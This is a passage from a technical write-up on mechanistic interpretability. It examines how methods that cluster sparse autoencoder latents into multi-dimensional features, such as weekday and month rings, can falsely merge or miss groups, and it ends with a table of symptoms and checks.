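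The Mistral search by Engels and colleagues returned groups of up to 1,000 latents, and the largest are more likely to result from chaining than to represent a single feature. They suggest hierarchical clustering with single linkage as a possible improvement. This method repeatedly merges the two groups that contain the most similar pair of latents. If it stops at a given threshold, it returns the same connected components as the plain algorithm, so it would not prevent chaining, though it would show how groups grow as the threshold falls.

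### Features that occur together

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish structural co-activation, in which latents fire together because they represent the same manifold, from correlational co-activation, in which separate concepts tend to appear together in the data. Raw co-activation counts include both kinds. Ising couplings remove a connection that other latents explain, but two features that directly depend on each other keep a strong coupling. Latents for latitude and longitude could therefore end up in one group if both fire on place names and on little else.

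Two independent features form a filled cloud in the readout, where one coordinate gives no information about the other. The separability index detects this independence if whitening has first removed any overlap between the two directions. Engels and colleagues considered two synthetic clouds, both of which scored below 0.5 bits, likely to be separable.

A shared topic can link latents that never fire on the same token. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) records whether each latent fired on each sample and calculates each pair's mutual information, scaled by how unpredictable the two latents are. It keeps the top one percent of pairs as links and groups the latents with Leiden, a refinement of the Louvain algorithm. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, one percent would be more than five million links, or about 330 per latent. The Mistral method starts with two links from each latent. A graph this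 dense favours broad groups, and longer samples would make grouping by topic more likely.

The readout of a topic group usually has one active latent per token, and the tokens are unrelated words from the same documents. A simple test is to shuffle each latent's activations independently among the tokens within each document. If two latents fire together about as often after shuffling as before, their shared documents explain the connection.

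### Exclusive categories that look like a ring

Dog breeds are mutually exclusive but don't form a continuous object. Cosine similarity can still group their latents if the decoder vectors share a direction for dogs, by the same calculation as for two circles with a shared component. The group can even look like a ring. If seven equally common categories each have their own axis, the seven points are equally far apart and, relative to their average, spread evenly over six dimensions. Every plane in those six dimensions then captures the same variance, so PCA can return any of them, including one where the points project onto a regular heptagon.

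Measuring how much of the variance two dimensions hold can distinguish a real circle from equidistant points that only look like one. Two dimensions hold all the variance of seven points on a circle, but any two of the six dimensions spanned by seven equidistant points hold only a third. With twelve equidistant points, the share falls to 18 percent. The test fails with three categories because three equidistant points always lie in a plane, so two dimensions hold all of their variance too.

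The mixture index also depends on how many dimensions it is calculated in. In the full space, six sevenths of the points are at zero on any one category's axis, so the index is at least 86 percent. In the heptagon projection it is 29 percent, the same as for the ideal week. Engels and colleagues calculated the index in planes, so they could have missed a mixture of this kind.

This objection doesn't apply to the weekday and month rings, because their points are in calendar order. Seven points placed at random around a ring have a 1 in 360 chance of being in calendar order, counting both directions. For twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. A group whose meaning is unknown has no expected order to check against.

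Levinson also compared groups of latents with the best single latent. One group has 26 latents, and the three corners of its triangle correspond to generic references, specific references, and references back to something already mentioned. The model's predictions differed almost twice as much between corners as within them, the largest ratio of any group, but position in the triangle predicted the next token no better than the best single latent did. Levinson concludes that groups like this probably encode discrete distinctions that a single dominant latent already captures.

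### General and specific latents

A larger SAE often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. A general latent may remain alongside them and become the hub of a co-activation group.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* applied the readout method of Engels and colleagues to such families. The resulting plots contained lines of points, each made up of documents that activated only one latent in the family. These lines are a warning sign of a false merge, but not proof of one, because a shattered manifold also produces one line per latent.

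The weekday group in GPT-2 small would also split up without its hub, so removing the hub doesn't show whether a group is a ring or a set of plain categories. A better check is to remove the general latent's direction from the specific latents' decoder vectors and compare what remains. If all pairs are about equally similar, the latents are probably plain categories. If each latent is closest to two neighbours in a meaningful order, the group may be a ring.

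Families can also be nested. When the researchers removed the general latents and rebuilt the graph, they found additional, smaller families, but the number of new ones dropped steeply after three rounds. A single pass can therefore miss some levels of a hierarchy.

### Latents that seem unrelated

Latents that represent the same feature may show no similarity by the chosen measure. Suppose a feature is a circle of radius 1 centred at (2, 2), with one latent for each axis. Both coordinates are always positive, so both latents fire whenever the feature is present. But their decoder vectors are at right angles, so a threshold on cosine similarity removes the link between them. Their activations are also uncorrelated across those tokens. Each latent on its own looks like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. Plotting one activation against the other, on tokens where both fire, reveals the circle.

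Grouping can miss mutually exclusive latents, which never fire on the same token and have a phi coefficient close to zero if they are rare. Mutual information ignores the sign of a relationship, but it is also small for rare exclusive latents. The scaled version in *Anatomy of Post-Training* is only about 0.0001 for two exclusive latents that each fire on 0.1 percent of samples, compared with about 0.19 for two latents that fire just as often but share 30 percent of their samples. A cut that keeps the strongest pairs would normally discard the exclusive pair.

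A missed grouping shows up as a readout with missing values, like the GPT-2 month group that lacked May. Selecting tokens with a general latent makes the exclusion easier to detect, and decoder similarity may find the missing latent. Engels and colleagues suggest using the higher of cosine and Jaccard similarity, which should recover some of these latents. But at a given threshold this can only add links, so it would also create more opportunities for chaining.

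Incomplete groups also distort interventions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) gives the example of one latent that fires if the previous token is "John" and another that fires if it is "Mary". Turning on the second without turning off the first makes the activation represent both names. This suggests testing a group's completeness by swapping its readout between two prompts. If the output still follows the original value, the group may be missing latents.

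### Split features and shared latents

A procedure can also split one manifold into several groups. Near-copies of a latent can use up its nearest-neighbour links, and spectral clustering must produce the requested number of groups even if it has to divide a feature. In synthetic tests by Bhalla and colleagues, the blocks of couplings fragmented when the SAE allowed many latents to fire.

Each fragment's readout covers only part of the range, such as an arc from Monday to Wednesday. Counting the dimensions of two groups' combined readout can help check whether they belong together. Two arcs of the same circle together span only two dimensions, whereas two unrelated planes span four.

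Most clustering methods assign each latent to a single group, which is a problem when one latent serves several features. In Levinson's small transformer, every token carried information about all five hidden processes, three with triangular geometries and two with disc-shaped ones. One latent fired near the top corner of all three triangles and near the centre of both discs. The clustering put it in a group that matched one triangle and predicted that process's state well (R² = 0.89). The latent's information about the other four processes stayed in the same group.

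When a latent serves more than one feature but can be assigned to only one group, the feature that receives it gets extra scatter in its readout, and the others may have gaps. Comparing the texts on which the latent fires with and without the rest of its group can reveal its second role. Allowing groups to overlap would avoid the forced choice but create more opportunities for false merges.

Shared directions cause a similar problem. *Decomposing Representation Space* adapted the clustering method of Engels and colleagues to divide GPT-2's entire activation space into perpendicular subspaces. It took each group's readout in turn, removed all directions already assigned to earlier groups, and kept the main directions of what was left. If weekdays and months share a direction for calendar terms, this procedure assigns it only to whichever group comes first.

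The researchers evaluated subspaces by swapping their contents between prompts. They ran five tests, each involving a known piece of information, such as the previous token or the last two digits of a year. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one accounts for nearly all of it, and they considered values above 0.6 satisfactory. Their own method, which learns the subspaces directly from activations, averaged 0.71 and clearly outperformed the baselines, including clustered SAE latents.

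A low score can indicate a split feature, but a high score doesn't rule out a false merge, because a single subspace containing everything would also concentrate the effect. The researchers also calculated versions of the score that adjust for each subspace's dimension and variance, which reduces the advantage of large subspaces.

### Sound groups that nobody inspects

A correct group can still be missed if a filter removes it or it ranks too low for anyone to look at. *Anatomy of Post-Training* drops all groups with fewer than four latents, which leaves 814 groups. This filter removes many accidental pairs, but it would also remove a group of three latents that captures a circle.

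The method used to rank groups can matter just as much. The GPT-2 month group fell from 28th to 105th when Engels and colleagues switched from ranking by the product of the two indices to their second scheme, which uses the better of a group's ranks on the two indices.

The second scheme favours groups that stand out on one index. At most two groups can share a position, one from each list, so a group ranked 105th cannot have been among the best 52 on either index. The months did fairly well on both, which gives them a higher place when groups are ranked by the product. Someone who inspected only the top 50 groups would have found the months with the product ranking and missed them with the second scheme. Using both rankings and adding a random sample from further down the list would reduce the risk of missing such groups.

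### How the threshold changes the weekday group

The Mistral weekday group survived over a fairly wide range of similarity thresholds and hardly depended on the number of neighbours. To compare settings, Engels and colleagues found the group in each result with the highest Jaccard similarity to the original. Jaccard similarity is the number of latents two groups share divided by the number in at least one of them.

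Jaccard similarity measures how much a group has changed, but it doesn't distinguish false merges from missed groupings. A hypothetical group of 10 weekday latents would score 0.5 if it gained 10 unrelated latents, and also if it lost 5 of its own. At a very low threshold, all 65,536 latents merge and the best match for the weekday group scores 0.0002. At a very high threshold, every latent is alone and the best match scores 0.1.

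The neighbour count had little effect, which suggests that chaining is not a major problem for this group. Using more neighbours makes the method more like the plain threshold algorithm, and the extra links could have connected the weekdays to other latents, but they rarely did. However, the comparison treats the original group as correct, so a weekday latent missing from both the original group and the new one would not lower the score. The stable range also applies to only one group, and features with fewer latents or a stronger shared direction may need a different threshold.

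### Precision and recall in a vision model

Measuring error rates requires known answers. In November 2026, Benou and Riklin Raviv reported error rates for CLIP, a model that represents images and text, in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*. They trained one SAE with 2,048 latents on representations of whole images and another with 8,192 latents on representations of small patches. They then tested whether firing statistics could link objects to their parts.

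The correct answers came from Part-ImageNet, a dataset that divides objects into 11 categories and labels their parts. A bird, for example, has a head, body, wing, foot and tail. For each category and each part, the researchers used the labels to select the latent that matched it best. They then scored the links between these latents in two ways:

- Co-occurrence is the share of a part latent's total activation that falls on images where the category latent fires.
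- Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) is the PMI measure described earlier, with negative values set to zero.

They compared both with links that their own system, LG-SAE, learned during training, and chose thresholds that gave all three methods the same overall density of links. False merges lower precision, the share of proposed links that are correct, while missed groupings lower recall, the share of correct links that a method finds.

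| Method | Precision, TopK | Recall, TopK | Precision, BatchTopK | Recall, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI | 0.909 | 0.250 | 0.923 | 0.300 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.885 | 0.575 | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| Links learned by LG-SAE | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.897 | 0.889 |

The figures for the two statistical measures are consistent with a total of 40 correct links. With the TopK SAEs, PPMI found 10 of them and proposed one false link, while co-occurrence found 23 and proposed three false links. For both measures, missed links were therefore much more common than false ones.

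PPMI tends to give higher scores to pairs of rare latents, which may explain its low recall. If a bird latent fires on one image in 20, its PMI with any other latent cannot exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.3. Two latents that each fire on one image in 1,000 can reach almost 10. A single threshold for the whole dictionary therefore links rare latents more readily than latents for common categories. A lower threshold would have found more links, but probably with lower precision.

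Much of LG-SAE's lead came from a final stage that also retrained the patch SAE. Without this stage, its recall with BatchTopK was 0.675, not far above co-occurrence's. This suggests that changing the latents helped more than linking them better.

These error rates do not apply directly to manifolds. A wing and a bird are different features, so a link that is correct in this test would be a false merge in a procedure meant to put one feature in each group. All the correct links join latents that fire on the same images, so the test contains no shattered features. Selecting the latents by label also left far fewer possible wrong pairs than a search of the whole dictionary would.

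### Do groups survive a change of SAE?

Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs using optimal transport, which matches two sets of items with the smallest total difference. They found that the SAEs captured similar geometry for a manifold but had different individual decoder vectors. The similarity depended on examining one manifold at a time. On random training data, the SAEs' activations showed no clear alignment.

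They conclude that SAEs preserve the geometry that latents encode jointly, but not the individual latents. Part of this is expected because, as they note, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve the activations' geometry in some form. Strong alignment on a manifold shows that each SAE contains the necessary information, but not that a clustering procedure would find it. Testing that would require clustering each SAE's latents separately and comparing the groups' readouts on the same tokens, which they do not report.

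Weekday latents have similar directions across GPT-2 SAEs, which suggests that individual latents may be more stable when a feature has a few discrete values. With seven separate clusters, some latent directions fit better than others, but with a uniformly filled circle, any rotation of the latents fits equally well.

Repeating a search on a second SAE would help expose chains that depend on one accidental link, since these are unlikely to appear again. It would be less useful for detecting false merges that come from the data, such as those based on a shared topic or on features that usually occur together, because these would probably recur in every SAE trained on similar text.

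### Why diluted features are hard to group

Bhalla and colleagues explain the difficulty by analogy to magnets. Capture resembles atoms whose magnetic directions line up, and shattering resembles atoms that take opposite directions. Both states are ordered, so community detection on the absolute couplings |J| finds well-defined groups. Dilution mixes attraction and exclusion and is disordered, so the researchers expect no well-defined communities.

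Mixed signs cannot be the whole explanation, because taking absolute values removes them. In the idealized code for years, every pair of latents has either a positive or a negative coupling, so the 20 latents would still form a solid block. Pairs with little or no coupling are a more likely cause. Suppose each latent fires on 30 percent of a circle. If two latents were independent whenever the feature is present, they would fire together on 9 percent of the feature's tokens. Latents centred about 76 degrees apart overlap by the same amount, so they look unrelated on those tokens even though they belong to the same circle. Ising couplings also account for other latents, so the angle would differ, but pairs at spacings between those that give positive and negative couplings can still be weakly coupled.

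Latents that respond to several things blur the groups further by linking one feature's block to another's. Bhalla and colleagues therefore call grouping after training unreliable, though they consider it the best tool available for now. They add that the quality of the groups is limited by how well the SAE has divided the manifold.

They support the word "unreliable" by describing mechanisms rather than measuring an error rate, and they give no precision or recall for their groups in Llama. "Best available" is harder to judge because Dalili and Mahdavi did not compare their subspace-aware SAE with a full clustering of a flat SAE.

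### Symptoms and checks

The first five errors in the table are false merges, and the rest are missed groupings.

| Error | Symptom in the readout | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of similar latents | Many dimensions, with unrelated tokens along different components | Look for a single link whose removal splits the group |
| Independent features that occur together | Filled cloud in which one coordinate doesn't predict the other | Separability index after whitening |
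| Shared topic | Unrelated tokens from the same documents, usually with one latent active | Shuffle activations within each document |
| Exclusive categories with a shared direction | Equally distant clusters, sometimes an apparent ring | Share of variance in two dimensions; order around the ring |
| General and specific latents | One line of points per latent | Compare specific decoder vectors without the general direction |
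| Perpendicular latents | Separate one-dimensional readouts | Plot their activations against each other |
| Mutually exclusive latents | Missing values, such as one month | Look for exclusion among tokens that a general latent selects |
| One feature in several groups | Arcs or other partial shapes | Count the dimensions of the combined readout |
| Latent that serves two features | Extra scatter in one group, gaps in another | Compare its texts with and without the rest of the group |
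| Sound group filtered out or ranked low | Clear shape that nobody has looked at | Use a second ranking, a lower size limit and a random sample |
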